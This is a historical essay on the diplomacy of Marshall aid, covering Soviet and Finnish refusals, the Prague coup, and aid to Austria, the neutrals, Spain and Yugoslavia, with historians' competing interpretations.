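A more serious threat came from Congress in early 1949. Senator Owen Brewster proposed an amendment to stop aid to the Netherlands, and support for it grew. On 31 March, four days before the North Atlantic Treaty was signed, Acheson met Stikker. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of State* (1949) records that Acheson opposed the amendment but warned that the war in Indonesia gravely endangered the country's Marshall aid. He also said that Congress would not fund arms for the Netherlands until the Dutch settled with the Indonesians. Stikker replied that his government might reconsider signing the treaty.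 Acheson told him that the American promise of defence was valuable even without the weapons, and Stikker signed the treaty.

The Dutch resumed talks that spring and allowed the republican government to return to its capital. They transferred sovereignty on 27 December 1949, though they kept western New Guinea. Guerrilla fighting, a Security Council resolution and Hans Hirschfeld, the official in charge of Marshall aid in the Netherlands, had also been pushing them towards a settlement. According to the Dutch Australian Cultural Centre's summary of van der Eng's article, Hirschfeld argued that Dutch companies could keep their investments without Dutch rule if Indonesia guaranteed their property. Van der Eng therefore calls the aid a catalyst. The threat to the Netherlands' own aid and weapons probably hastened a retreat that was becoming attractive for other reasons, whereas the 1948 suspension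 changed very little.

### Three explanations of American influence

In a 1986 article, the Norwegian historian Geir Lundestad called the American position in Western Europe an "empire by invitation". European governments asked for American money and then for American protection, and often wanted more of both than Washington first offered. Sforza's request for a clearer threat against Italian voters fits this description well. But the Dutch did not invite American pressure over Indonesia, and nearly a third of Italian voters chose parties that opposed the American role. In a later chapter in *Empire by Integration*, Lundestad emphasises how much freedom the Americans left Europeans to organise themselves.

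Michael Hogan, an American historian, argued in a 1987 book that Washington was trying to export its own economic model: a large single market, managed by central institutions, in which business, labour and government worked together. His argument matches what Hoffman asked for in 1949 better than it matches the results, as Hogan partly accepts, because the Europeans kept their tariffs and a weak OEEC.

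The British historian Alan Milward argued in 1984 that European governments took the money but followed their own plans, and that they built lasting institutions only where these served national needs. His strongest evidence is the Schuman Plan, which France proposed to secure its supply of coke and limit German power. Britain's refusal to join a customs union also supports his argument.

The EPU is harder to reconcile with Milward's argument. Its members wanted to trade with one another, but they needed gold and dollars to cover the gap between debtors and creditors, and the United States supplied them. Crafts adds that Marshall aid gave the Americans leverage to bring countries into the union and make them lower barriers to West German goods. The aid changed policy by paying for something that governments already partly wanted. It had much less effect when Washington asked Britain to end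 its Commonwealth preferences or the Dutch to end a war.

### Aid and the promise of defence

The North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949 committed the United States to treat an attack on any member as an attack on all. European governments had begun asking for such a commitment before any Marshall aid arrived. Bevin raised the idea of a Western security system with Marshall in December 1947. In March 1948 Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a defence pact in Brussels and sought American support for it. They feared the Soviet Union, and some still feared Germany, so they had reason to want American protection with or without aid.

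Marshall aid and NATO membership did not always go together. Canada joined without receiving aid, while Sweden, Ireland and Austria received aid but did not join, although Austria was still under Allied occupation. Aid may still have helped indirectly, because French and Italian membership depended on having governments that wanted to join, and American money helped those governments. The American promise of defence in turn made it safer for France to accept stronger German industry, which the Marshall Plan had needed from the start.

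Dobson and Marsh observe in *US Europe 1950–89* that by the early 1950s economic aid could no longer decide outcomes in Western Europe. Washington could then bargain with military aid and the promise of defence, and it used both to press for a European Defence Community, a joint army that would include West German troops. In 1953 Congress held back part of its military aid to encourage the Europeans to ratify the treaty creating the army, and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles threatened an "agonizing reappraisal" of American policy if they did not. The French National Assembly rejected the treaty in August 1954. France remained in NATO, and the United States continued to defend it.

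## Why did the Soviet Union refuse?

Marshall did not exclude the Soviet Union in his Harvard speech, and a week later he told reporters that his offer included it. Soviet leaders spent most of June trying to find out what the offer was. They wanted American credits to rebuild after the German invasion, but they also wanted to keep the control over eastern Europe that they had won in the war. They gave up on the credits when they decided that the Americans would use the money to weaken that control.

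### Advice and instructions in June

*New Evidence on the Soviet Rejection of the Marshall Plan, 1947* (Parrish and Narinsky, 1994) contains two separate accounts of the weeks before the refusal, based on newly opened Soviet records. The first report to reach Moscow was a 9 June cable from Nikolai Novikov, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, who thought Marshall's speech showed "the outlines of a Western European bloc directed against us". In his own copy of the speech, the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, underlined Marshall's warning about what a European collapse would do to the American economy and his statement that Europeans should draw up the programme themselves.

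The Soviet government did not know how much money was on offer or on what terms. Molotov's deputy asked the British ambassador and the French chargé d'affaires, who had nothing to add to Marshall's speech. On 21 June the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, accepted the Anglo-French invitation to talks in Paris anyway. The next day Molotov told his ambassadors in Warsaw, Prague and Belgrade to encourage those governments to ask to take part in the programme too.

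Molotov also asked for an assessment from Yevgeny Varga, an influential Soviet economist. Varga reported on 24 June that the United States was heading for a depression. He expected production to fall by a fifth and ten million people to be out of work. He argued that the United States had to export billions of dollars' worth of goods on credit to soften the slump, even to customers who could never pay, and that it meant to get as much political advantage as possible in return. Clayton had made a milder version of the same argument in Washington.

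Varga did not advise Molotov to refuse. He thought that if the Americans had to lend, a stubborn negotiator might get the credits without the conditions. But he was wary of Marshall's demand for a single European request, which he thought would let Washington press for a reunited capitalist Germany and an end to the "iron curtain", and blame Moscow if the plan failed.

Novikov was gloomier in a second cable the same day. He described the plan as a subtler version of the Truman Doctrine and doubted that the Americans wanted the Soviet Union in it. He still recommended going to Paris, where the delegation could learn the terms, ask for priority for the Allied countries that had suffered most in the war, raise German reparations again and perhaps keep a western bloc from forming.

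Molotov's instructions for the delegation, which he sent to Stalin on 25 June, followed this advice. The delegates were to find out the form, size and conditions of the aid, insist that each country list its own needs, and oppose any condition that limited a country's sovereignty. They were also to keep Germany off the agenda. V. I. Yerofeyev, who worked in Molotov's secretariat, told Narinsky in 1992 that Molotov had hoped for something like Lend-Lease, the wartime programme under which the United States had shipped supplies to its allies without managing their economies.

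### The talks in Paris

Molotov arrived with more than a hundred people, far more than he would have needed if he had come only to refuse. The talks opened on 27 June, and a French diplomat found him "unusually mild". He first proposed asking Washington how much it would give and whether Congress would approve it. Nobody could answer those questions before the Europeans had a plan, and he soon dropped the idea.

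Bevin and his French counterpart, Georges Bidault, wanted a committee to examine each country's resources, compare the requests and fit them into one programme. Molotov wanted to add the requests together and send Washington the total. According to Kaplan and Mastný's *Stalin, Czechoslovakia, and the Marshall Plan*, he would accept a steering committee if it did not inquire into resources and gave Germany and its former allies at most a consultative role.

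Early on 30 June Molotov received a cable from Andrei Vyshinsky, another of his deputies, with intelligence from London. Soviet informants in the British Foreign Office had learned what Clayton and British ministers had agreed there the week before. Clayton and the ministers wanted a main committee with subcommittees for coal, steel, transport and food, all outside the United Nations. They regarded Germany as the key to European recovery and would oppose paying the Soviet Union reparations out of current German production.

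Narinsky compared the cable with the American and British records and found that it reported the main results accurately. He thinks the cable hardened Molotov's stand. But Molotov's instructions already ruled out most of what Clayton and Bevin had agreed on, so the cable probably confirmed a deadlock rather than causing one. That night Molotov telegraphed Stalin that he did not expect any joint decision. He walked out on 2 July after warning that the Anglo-French plan would split Europe into two groups of states.

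### What Moscow would not accept

The quarrel over procedure mattered because the committee could change what aid a country received. If Poland asked for American machinery to build a steelworks, Molotov's procedure would send the request to Washington with everyone else's. Under the Anglo-French procedure, Poland would first have to report how much coal and steel it produced and where it sold them. The committee might then reply that French mills could make the steel sooner if they had more Polish coal. In that case, Poland would get mining equipment instead of a steelworks, and its coal would go west.

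The Soviet government did not want foreigners examining its own economy either. It treated production figures and gold reserves as state secrets, and that same June it tightened the penalties for disclosing them.

Moscow also objected to the role such a plan would give eastern Europe. Before the war the region had mostly sold food and raw materials to the West and bought manufactured goods. Molotov's instructions required the delegation to oppose any plan that restored this pattern and held back eastern industry. Eastern governments could reasonably share that worry, but the Soviet Union also had an interest of its own. Since 1945 it had used bilateral trade agreements to redirect their trade towards itself. If Poland could earn its living by selling coal to France, it would depend less on Moscow.

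Germany was the hardest issue. The Soviet Union wanted reparations in goods from German factories as well as dismantled machinery. But steel sent to Russia as reparations could not also help rebuild France, or earn money to feed the Germans who had made it. Britain and the United States were already paying for food in their zones and did not want to pay for Soviet reparations indirectly. Molotov refused any use of German resources in the programme until the Allies settled reparations and put the Ruhr under four-power control. He wanted to keep the subject in the Allied Control Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

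### Changing orders to the allies

On 4 July Britain and France invited 22 governments to a second conference, to open in Paris on 12 July. Moscow changed its mind three times in four days about what its allies should do:

| Date | Message from Moscow to communist leaders |
|---|---|
| 5 July | Go to Paris, oppose the plan, then leave and take other delegations with you |
| Evening of 6 July | Polish and Yugoslav envoys should come to Moscow to agree on a common line |
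| Night of 6 July | Do not reply to the invitation before 10 July |
| Night of 7 July | Do not go; each government may give its own reasons |

The first order would have used the allies to wreck the conference, but some of them might have stayed. Communists did not fully control the diplomatic services of Poland and Czechoslovakia, and the Soviet ambassador in Paris warned that the Czechoslovak delegate favoured the West. Western communist parties would also have found it harder to campaign against a plan that eastern governments were helping to draft.

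Poland wanted to attend the conference. On 7 July its foreign minister, Zygmunt Modzelewski, told the American ambassador, Stanton Griffis, that he was certain his government would accept. Two days later he told Griffis that it would not. He said that Britain and France would run the conference, Poland would get little and Germany would come first. Griffis found him apologetic and concluded that a "higher authority" had overruled him. Romania also refused and, according to the Wilson Center's *Romania and the Marshall Plan*, kept refusing despite further invitations and explanations from the West. Yugoslavia and Finland declined as well.

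Czechoslovakia's cabinet, a coalition led by the Communist Klement Gottwald, had already voted unanimously on 4 July to attend the conference. At the same meeting it decided to send a delegation to Moscow. When the Soviet chargé d'affaires brought the order to withdraw on 8 July, Gottwald told him it was too late and that the rest of the government would not support the Communists.

The delegation flew to Moscow the next morning. Stalin seems to have seen Gottwald alone first, since Gottwald's telegram home mentioned two audiences. Kaplan and Mastný print the Czechoslovak minutes of the second, which began late that night. Stalin told the ministers that the credits were "very uncertain" and that the great powers were using them as a pretext to form a western bloc and isolate the Soviet Union. He said their friendship with the Soviet Union depended on whether they attended.

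Jan Masaryk, the non-Communist foreign minister, explained that Czechoslovakia depended on the West for 60% to 80% of its raw materials. He asked whether the delegate could go to Paris for one day and leave the next. Stalin refused, because even that would be "a break in the front". Instead, he offered to buy Czech drilling pipes, railway wagons, electric motors, glass and shoes. Gottwald said that his country needed at least 300,000 tonnes of wheat after a poor harvest, and Stalin promised 200,000.

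The cabinet in Prague withdrew its acceptance on 10 July after a long argument. Masaryk reportedly told friends that he had gone to Moscow as the minister of a sovereign state and come back as a lackey of the Soviet government.

Historians disagree about how much pressure Stalin needed to make Czechoslovakia cancel its acceptance. Narinsky says Stalin was enraged and insisted on an immediate visit. By Gottwald's account, Stalin then furiously demanded in private that the government cancel, and Gottwald promised that it would. Mastný objects that the government had planned the visit before the dispute, that no Soviet troops were in the country and that Masaryk promised to comply before Gottwald did. President Edvard Beneš had made deference to Moscow the basis of Czechoslovak foreign policy since 1943. France and Britain had abandoned Czechoslovakia to Hitler at Munich in 1938, so its ministers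 relied on the Soviet Union for protection against Germany, and American credits could not replace that protection.

### Was the offer sincere?

American officials discussed eastern Europe on 28 May, a week before Marshall spoke. According to the State Department summary, Clayton thought eastern Europe needed western Europe more than the reverse. He argued that eastern coal and grain would come west in any case, because eastern countries had to earn foreign currency. The officials agreed that these countries should be able to join if they stopped directing their economies almost entirely towards the Soviet Union.

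They also discussed running the programme through the United Nations' Economic Commission for Europe, to which the Soviet Union belonged. Clayton firmly opposed this because he expected Moscow to frighten the smaller members into blocking everything. The Marshall Foundation's *Reminiscences of William Lockart Clayton* (2014) quotes a line from the memorandum he had sent Marshall the day before, that the United States "must run this show". Kennan later wrote in his memoirs that he had advised Marshall to "play it straight". Under this approach, the Americans would ask the Soviet Union to contribute as well as receive aid if it responded well. If it was unwilling, it would exclude itself, and the United States would not be the one dividing Europe.

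Bevin and Bidault were less open-minded. They invited Molotov partly because the French and Italian governments had both just pushed communists out of office and could not risk appearing to shut out Moscow too. Both privately told the American ambassador in Paris that they hoped the Soviets would refuse.

Congress would have been another obstacle to Soviet participation. In May it had voted $400 million to help Greece and Turkey resist communist pressure, and the Republicans who controlled it wanted to cut spending. Clayton warned British ministers in June that Americans would not approve money for the Soviet Union without a radical change in its policy. If Molotov had stayed in the talks, Truman would have had to ask this Congress to fund Soviet recovery or find a way to push the Soviets out. That autumn, Bidault said Molotov had "chosen the only way to lose for sure", and Narinsky also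 calls the walkout a serious blunder.

The invitation to Moscow was therefore genuine only in that the Americans would probably have let the Soviet Union join on terms they did not expect it to accept. They were more serious about inviting the eastern European countries. Bevin told Clayton that "Russia cannot hold its satellites against the attraction of fundamental help", and Stalin feared losing them in this way.

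### Had Stalin already decided?

That September, Andrei Zhdanov, the party secretary who dealt with foreign communists, claimed that Moscow had always known it would refuse and had gone to Paris only to expose the plan. The American ambassador in Moscow had predicted much the same on 23 June. Both men had reasons to say this, because Zhdanov was covering up a change of policy and the ambassador already believed that Soviet aims were hostile.

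Soviet records suggest that Moscow had not decided to refuse from the start. It urged Poland and Czechoslovakia to apply, and it told communist leaders one thing on 5 July and the opposite on the night of 7 July, neither of which it needed to do if it had already settled on refusal. Parrish concludes that Stalin still hoped for limited cooperation with the West and gave it up only when the plan seemed to threaten eastern Europe. The historian Geoffrey Roberts, in a 1994 article, likewise describes a leadership that hoped for credits but feared a western bloc. Molotov recalled in old age that his ministry had at first wanted all the socialist countries to take part.

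Stalin had not decided to refuse aid before Paris, but he had already decided to refuse the conditions. Narinsky points out that the instructions of 25 June forbade any joint assessment of resources, which the British, French and Americans all considered essential. Stalin would have taken money without inspection, but nobody was offering it on those terms.

When Parrish wrote, historians had no record of what the Politburo said about the plan, and he could not confirm that Stalin had read Varga's report. The American economist Benn Steil dates the start of the Cold War to 7 July 1947, when Moscow told its allies not to take part, according to a review of his book by MHHV, an Australian military history society.

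### The Cominform, the Molotov Plan and Comecon

In a September speech to the United Nations, reprinted as *Vyshinsky criticism of Truman Doctrine*, Vyshinsky argued that the plan would put European countries under American economic and political control and set a western bloc, including western Germany, against the East.

Later that month nine communist parties met in Poland and founded the Cominform to coordinate their work. Zhdanov told them the world had divided into two camps, one led by the United States and the other by the Soviet Union. Parrish found that the phrase "two camps" was missing from early drafts of the speech, which suggests Moscow was still working out its response in September. Zhdanov also attacked the French and Italian parties for relying on elections and coalitions. Within weeks both countries had violent strikes, which disrupted recovery for a time but pushed both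 governments to the right and closer to Washington.

Moscow had to offer its allies something to replace the aid they had turned down. In July and August 1947 it signed trade agreements with most of them, which western newspapers called the Molotov Plan. After a severe drought in Czechoslovakia, it increased the grain it had promised the country to about 600,000 tonnes, and in January 1948 it gave Poland a credit of about $450 million for industrial equipment. These deals helped, but the Soviet Union was also taking reparations and cheap goods out of the region. The economist Paul Marer later estimated that it removed about $14 billion from eastern Europe after the war, mostly from East Germany. That is slightly more than the United States gave western Europe under the Marshall Plan.

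The Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria founded Comecon in January 1949 as a counterpart to the OEEC. Comecon had no large fund to distribute. While Stalin was alive, its members still traded mainly through bilateral agreements and had nothing like the European Payments Union to link them.

### The Prague coup

After July 1947, Czechoslovakia still had a free press, several parties and a government that the Communists led but did not control. They had won 38% of the vote in 1946, and the next election was due in the spring of 1948. At the Cominform meeting, the Czechoslovak delegate, Rudolf Slánský, complained that "reactionary" forces were still strong and that his party was especially weak in the Foreign Ministry.

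American planners foresaw that success in France and Italy might lead Moscow to take away the Czechs' remaining freedom. In the State Department's *Résumé of World Situation*, written in November, Kennan's staff reported that the communist advance in western Europe had halted, partly because of the prospect of American aid. They thought this would force Moscow to tighten its hold on the East and probably to clamp down completely on Czechoslovakia.

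On 20 February 1948 twelve non-communist ministers resigned because the Communists were packing the police with their own supporters. They expected Beneš to refuse the resignations or call an early election. Gottwald instead brought trade unionists and an armed militia onto the streets, and on 25 February Beneš accepted a cabinet that the Communists controlled. A Soviet deputy foreign minister, Valerian Zorin, had arrived just before the crisis, officially to oversee the grain deliveries. Masaryk stayed on as foreign minister and died on 10 March in a fall from a window of his ministry.

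The coup also had local causes. The Communists feared losing votes in the coming election, and their opponents resigned without a plan for what to do if Beneš gave in to the Communists. The party had probably lost some support because it had to defend the refusal of Marshall aid during a drought. But Gottwald already wanted full power, and nobody can show that he would have waited if Marshall had never made his speech.

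### How divided was Europe already?

The British scholars Michael Cox and Caroline Kennedy-Pipe blame Washington for much of the division in *The tragedy of American diplomacy?* They argue that the Soviet Union still wanted to cooperate and that the United States did not sincerely mean to include it in the offer. The American historian Marc Trachtenberg replied in *The Marshall Plan as Tragedy*. He has long argued that American leaders had in practice accepted Soviet control of eastern Europe by the end of 1945, and that the dangerous quarrel was over Germany.

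Much of the division of Europe predates the offer. Polish Communists had rigged an election in January 1947, the same month that Britain and the United States merged their German zones. The Communists forced out Hungary's non-communist prime minister, Ferenc Nagy, at the end of May, a few days before Marshall spoke, although Parrish lists his fall among the consequences of the Marshall Plan. Soviet power in Poland and Hungary rested on the army and the police, and would have existed without any American aid.

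The offer ended countries' ability to deal with both sides. In June 1947 Czechoslovakia could be Moscow's ally and still trade mostly with the West, and Polish diplomats could look forward to American credits with Soviet encouragement. By mid-July both countries had to choose a side, and neither could safely choose the credits. Soviet policy at home also became more restrictive. Varga had argued in a book that western governments might manage their economies well enough to avoid another great depression, which implied that Moscow could coexist with them for a long time. Later in 1947 the Soviet press attacked him for it, and he had to recant.

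Narinsky thinks the result suited both governments to some extent. The Soviet Union kept eastern Europe and tightened its control there, while the United States could organise western Europe without bargaining with Molotov over every decision.

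## What did the countries in between do?

Poland and Czechoslovakia gave up the aid within days of Moscow's order. Of seven other countries on the edges of the two blocs, four joined the OEEC, one of them without taking any aid, and three stayed outside it but received American money by other routes.

| Country | Member of the OEEC? | American money | Soviet forces there in 1947 |
|---|---|---|---|
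| Finland | No | About $135 million in bank credits approved by the end of 1948 | A leased naval base |
| Austria | Yes | $677.8 million in Marshall aid | An army occupying the east |
| Sweden | Yes | $107.3 million in Marshall aid | None |
| Switzerland | Yes | None | None |
| Ireland | Yes | $147.5 million in Marshall aid, mostly loans | None |
| Spain | Not until 1959 | $62.5 million in loans that Congress authorised in 1950, then aid in return for bases | None |
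| Yugoslavia | No | $121 million in credits and grants by the end of 1950, and much more later | None |

### Finland's refusal

Finland had fought the Soviet Union twice since 1939, the second time alongside Germany. Under the armistice of 1944 it gave up territory, leased Moscow a naval base at Porkkala, about twelve miles from Helsinki, and agreed to pay $300 million of reparations in goods, one and a half times its exports in 1938. Moscow needed the goods and, as Androsova notes in *The Economic Basis of Soviet Post-War Policy in Finland*, tied the deliveries to its own five-year plans. A Soviet-led Allied Control Commission in Helsinki checked that the Finns kept the terms.

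Finnish exporters and President Juho Paasikivi were keen on the Marshall Plan. Paasikivi also feared that refusing it would make Finland look like part of the East, according to *USSR and the Compelled Refusal of Finland on the Marshall Plan* (Rupasov, 2018).

The British and French envoys delivered their invitation on 4 July 1947. The next day the Soviet envoy, Alexander Abramov, handed over a note criticising the plan, but the Finnish foreign minister, Carl Enckell, came away thinking Finland could do as it liked. The cabinet's draft reply accepted the invitation and put off a final decision until Finland had seen the full programme.

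On 8 July Prime Minister Mauno Pekkala, who belonged to a communist-led alliance, hosted General Savonenkov of the Control Commission for dinner. Savonenkov told him that Moscow expected Finland to stay away from Paris and that the Finnish public must not hear of this. Paasikivi distrusted Pekkala and suspected a trick by the Finnish communists, so he sent Enckell and another minister to ask Abramov. Abramov confirmed the message and said Moscow would treat attendance as a hostile act.

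Ministers who had wanted to go now did not want to be responsible for a conflict with Moscow, and on 10 July the cabinet decided to decline. Paasikivi turned to parliament's foreign affairs committee, where a majority still wanted to send an economic delegation. The cabinet would not change its mind, and he gave in on 11 July.

The peace treaty made the threat hard to ignore. Finland had signed it in February, but the Soviet Union had not ratified it, and the Control Commission would stay until it did. The Finns also hoped for easier reparations. In their reply to Britain and France, they cited the unsettled treaty as a reason for declining, and the Soviet mission in Helsinki later complained that this wording left a loophole for working with the West. Moscow ratified the treaty at the end of August. Finland 100's *Important dates* dates the commission's departure to 26 September, four days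 after the delegates at the Paris conference signed their report.

Finland did use the loophole. The British Foreign Office asked for estimates of Finnish timber exports for 1948 to 1951 and promised to keep the source out of the conference records. Johan Nykopp, the head of the Finnish Foreign Ministry's trade department, supplied the figures and mentioned how much coal and coke Finland needed.

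### Dollars by another route

The Finns already had another source of dollars in the Export-Import Bank, an American government bank that lends foreigners money to buy American goods. *Credits of Export-Import Bank to Finland, 1945-48* (Heikkilä, 1982) traces the bank's loans through American and Finnish records. The bank approved $35 million in January 1946 and $25 million a year later, as well as smaller sums for cotton.

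American lending had helped Germany pay reparations after the First World War, and the State Department did not want these loans to do the same for Finland. But if Finland bought American coal on credit, it could use more of its own income to build ships for the Soviet Union as reparations. To limit this, American officials halved a Finnish request for iron and steel, and later loans went to the wood and paper industries instead of the engineering works that supplied the Soviets. Finland did not have to start repaying most of the money until the early 1950s, when the reparations were due to end.

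By the end of 1948 the bank had approved about $135 million for Finland, more than for Denmark, Norway and Sweden combined, although the Finnish total probably includes loans from 1939 and 1940. But those three countries also had Marshall aid, and Finland had to repay everything with interest, mostly at 2.5% to 3.5%. The Finnish negotiator gathered that socialist policies might end the credits. Heikkilä found no sign that the Americans wanted communists out of Finland's government, as they did in Italy.

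The Americans became more cautious in early 1948, when communists took power in Prague and Stalin demanded a military treaty with Finland. In *YYA and the fear of a coup in spring 1948*, published on jkpaasikivi.fi, the historian Kimmo Rentola describes how Paasikivi played for time and obtained milder terms than Hungary and Romania. Finland promised to defend its territory if Germany or a German ally attacked the Soviet Union through Finland, and the treaty's preamble recognised its wish to stay out of conflicts between the great powers. Rentola thinks Stalin settled for this because a communist takeover would have needed substantial military action while he faced trouble in Germany and Yugoslavia.

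The communist-led alliance lost 13 seats in the July election and left the government. In November the Export-Import Bank approved another $10 million for Finland, even though some State Department officials worried that the country might soon end up behind the Iron Curtain.

Finland still lost business by staying outside the Marshall Plan. In March 1949 Nykopp complained to Soviet trade officials that Canadian wood pulp, paid for with Marshall dollars, was replacing Finnish pulp in western Germany at much lower prices. He also wanted Polish coal, but Poland did not want enough Finnish goods in exchange, and Finland had no hard currency to pay the difference.

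That June, Moscow helped with a three-way deal that was a small forerunner of the European Payments Union. Finland sent the Soviet Union goods worth 80 million roubles, the Soviet Union sent Poland goods of the same value, and Poland sent Finland coal. A similar deal with Czechoslovakia brought Finland sugar, machinery and chemicals. Prefabricated wooden houses made up nearly half of what Finland sent under the two agreements. Moscow had also halved the remaining reparations in 1948, at the request of Finland's communist ministers. By 1953 the Soviet Union accounted for 23% of Finnish trade, up from 13% in 1949.

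### Austria and the limits of Soviet pressure

Austria took the aid even though it had far more Soviet soldiers on its soil than Finland did. The Soviet army occupied the east of the country, including the oil fields. Each of the four Allies held a sector of Vienna, but the city lay inside the Soviet zone, so the Soviets could have blockaded it as they later blockaded West Berlin. Austria went to the Paris conference anyway, joined the OEEC and signed its agreement with the United States on 2 July 1948.

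Austria needed food above all. Its Marshall aid came entirely as grants and amounted to nearly $100 per person, compared with about $65 in France or Britain.

Moscow could hurt Austria in several ways. It ran several hundred formerly German-owned firms in its zone, took the oil, and until 1955 held up the treaty that would end the occupation. The State Department made emergency plans in case of a communist coup.

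The Soviet Union could not easily stop the Austrian government from accepting American help. One elected government served all four zones, and the communists had won only about 5% of the vote in 1945. Under an Allied agreement of June 1946, most Austrian laws took effect after 31 days unless all four powers objected. Austria could also sign an agreement with any one of the four without asking the others. Most of the investment then went to the western zones, where the Soviets could not seize it. It funded, for example, the steelworks at Linz and the hydroelectric dams at Kaprun.

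Judging by the number of Soviet soldiers therefore gives the wrong answer for both Austria and Finland. It mattered more whether Moscow could punish a government without confronting another great power. American, British and French troops held the rest of Austria, so a blockade or coup in the east would probably have split the country and left most of it in Western hands. Finland had no Western troops and no promise of defence. Eero Wuori, one of Paasikivi's closest advisers, had warned him in early 1946 that the Western powers could do little for Finland.

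The timing of Finland's refusal is good evidence that Soviet pressure decided it, rather than the size of the offer or a lesser need for aid than Austria's. Finnish communists did argue that their country was not badly enough off to go to Paris. But the cabinet was leaning towards acceptance on 8 July and voted to decline on 10 July, after Savonenkov's message. Finland's needs were the same on both days, and nobody had yet said how much money it might get.

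### Sweden, Switzerland and Ireland

The three western neutrals had no Soviet troops to worry about. They joined mainly because Western Europe was reorganising its trade and they could not risk being left out.

Sweden had come through the war with its factories intact, but by 1947 it had used up most of its dollars and needed coal. It also wanted to stay on good terms with Moscow, to which it had granted a large trade credit in 1946. About $20 million of its Marshall aid came as loans, and most of the rest came as conditional grants like Belgium's, which Sweden had to match with credit to other members. The aid therefore gave Sweden dollars but did not make it much richer.

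Switzerland did not need dollars, because it had a hard currency that its neighbours were short of. It joined the OEEC to have a say in European trade, on condition that it could remain neutral, reject decisions it disliked and trade with whomever it chose. It took no aid and signed no aid agreement, so the ECA had nothing to withhold from it.

Washington put pressure on these countries through its exports instead. A Swiss or Swedish firm could buy a restricted American machine and sell it on to the Soviet Union. According to Hanhimaki (1996), the National Security Council decided in April 1951 to refuse the most strategic goods to countries that allowed such sales, though it left some room for exceptions. The policy threatened manufacturers who relied on American materials.

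Neither government would join CoCom, the Western committee on strategic exports, because an open embargo against one side would have damaged its claim to be neutral. In the summer of 1951, both gave Washington part of what it wanted by quietly agreeing to restrict strategic sales to the East. For many goods, the Swiss promised only to keep sales near their previous level.

Ireland wanted a grant of dollars to buy grain, fuel and tobacco, but it received about $128 million of its aid as loans. Its ministers also hoped the United States would help end the partition of the island, but it did not. Despite the aid, Ireland refused to join NATO in 1949 because it would not enter an alliance with Britain while Northern Ireland remained British. When Congress tied further aid to defence in 1951, Ireland declined to give the required military assurances and lost the little aid that remained.

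### Spain

Spain was short of food, fuel and cotton and would gladly have joined the Marshall Plan. The Soviet Union had no means of stopping it, but western European governments did not want Spain to take part. General Francisco Franco had won power with German and Italian help, and in 1946 the United Nations had recommended that its members withdraw their ambassadors from Madrid. Britain and France did not invite him to Paris. Many French and British voters despised his regime, and his presence would have made it easier for communists to argue against the plan.

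The US House of Representatives voted on 30 March 1948 to add Spain to the programme. The Truman administration objected, and negotiators from the two houses removed the provision before the final vote.

Attitudes toward Spain softened as the Cold War grew worse. Congress authorised $62.5 million in loans to the country in 1950, and in 1953 Franco let the United States build air and naval bases there in return for economic and military aid. He ruled until his death in 1975.

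### Yugoslavia before and after the split

Moscow's pressure does not explain Yugoslavia's refusal in 1947 very well. Josip Broz Tito's communists had won power largely with their own army, no Soviet troops occupied the country, and Tito was among Stalin's keenest followers. His relations with Washington were terrible. Yugoslav forces had shot down two American transport planes in 1946, and he was helping the communist side in Greece's civil war.

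Tito would not let Stalin run his government, however, and on 28 June 1948 the Cominform expelled Yugoslavia. Cominform members cut off trade, and New World Encyclopedia's *Tito-Stalin split* reports that they arranged thousands of border incidents. Tito now needed food, raw materials and credit from the West, but he meant to keep one-party rule and his programme of heavy industry.

American help to Yugoslavia began modestly. In July 1948 the United States released Yugoslav gold it had frozen during the war, after Yugoslavia agreed to compensate Americans for nationalised property. The Export-Import Bank approved a first loan of $20 million in September 1949. After drought ruined the 1950 harvest, Congress voted for emergency food aid.

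By the end of 1950, the United States had provided Yugoslavia with $121 million in economic aid, Britain $48 million and France $4 million, according to the State Department's *Final Report of the Tripartite Official Conversations Concerning Economic Aid to Yugoslavia* from June 1951. Yugoslavia was still in financial trouble because it owed $182 million abroad, almost as much as it had earned from exports in 1949.

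The three governments' officials then estimated what Yugoslavia would need from January 1951 to June 1952. They expected a deficit of $133 million in ordinary trade, plus $62 million for food after the drought and about $50 million for goods that either soldiers or civilians could use. After adding some debts and other payments, they set a ceiling of $265 million. Yugoslavia already had $140 million towards this, so the three governments would give up to $125 million in grants, of which the United States would pay 65%, or about $81 million.

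In return, the officials wanted regular figures on trade and payments, descriptions of large building projects and proof that Belgrade was trying to balance its foreign accounts. They also wanted less spending on new factories and better incentives for farmers. Yugoslavs were already consuming so little that the officials thought further cuts might bring down the regime. They could check progress by releasing the money in stages, as the ECA did with counterpart funds.

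Their report did not call for free elections, private ownership or Yugoslav membership in the OEEC. They thought they could lose what they were paying for if they pressed Tito too hard, and they planned to present their proposals as still open to change. That December, John Campbell, the State Department official in charge of Balkan affairs, told the Bureau of the Budget in *The Officer in Charge of Balkan Affairs (Campbell) to George W. Lawson* that American policy was to exploit the break between Tito and Stalin and keep the strategic advantages of Yugoslav independence.

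This gave Tito a strong bargaining position. A January 1951 *Memorandum of Conversation* by Gannett records an official telling the World Bank how important it was to the White House and the State and Defense Departments that Tito get the help he needed. A threat to let his economy collapse would therefore not have been believable.

### Did looser terms work better?

The aid helped keep Yugoslavia out of the Soviet bloc. Tito's government survived the blockade and the drought. He had closed the border to the Greek communists in July 1949, which helped end the Greek civil war, though they had sided with Stalin and he had his own reasons to abandon them. Laković and Tasić's *In NATO's Backyard* lists a stronger southern flank for NATO among the benefits of the military cooperation that followed. In 1954 Yugoslavia signed a defence pact with Greece and Turkey, both NATO members.

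But Tito did not become a dependable partner. He made peace with the new Soviet leaders in 1955 and recognised East Germany in 1957. TIME's *Yugoslavia the cold eye* reported that the exasperated State Department was "reappraising" its aid to Yugoslavia, which had passed $1.5 billion since 1948. West Germany received less under the Marshall Plan, although Yugoslavia's total covered a longer period and seems to include arms. In 1961 Tito hosted the first summit of the non-aligned countries, which refused to join either bloc.

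It is hard to tell how much the looser terms contributed. The original package did not require elections or alignment with American foreign policy either. Yugoslavia avoided the joint programme, with its shared scrutiny and trade targets. But in 1947 Tito would probably have refused the money even without those obligations, because he was still following Moscow. Stalin's break with him made Western aid possible, and the light conditions let him accept it without giving up control at home.

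Finland is better evidence that the form of an offer matters. Moscow called attending the Paris conference a hostile act because the conference was organising a Western group. But it had expected the Finns to seek American loans after the war, and it did not make them leave the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, which admitted them soon after they declined to attend. A loan from the Export-Import Bank also provided dollars, without making Finland a member of the Western group or requiring it to submit its plans to a committee in Paris.

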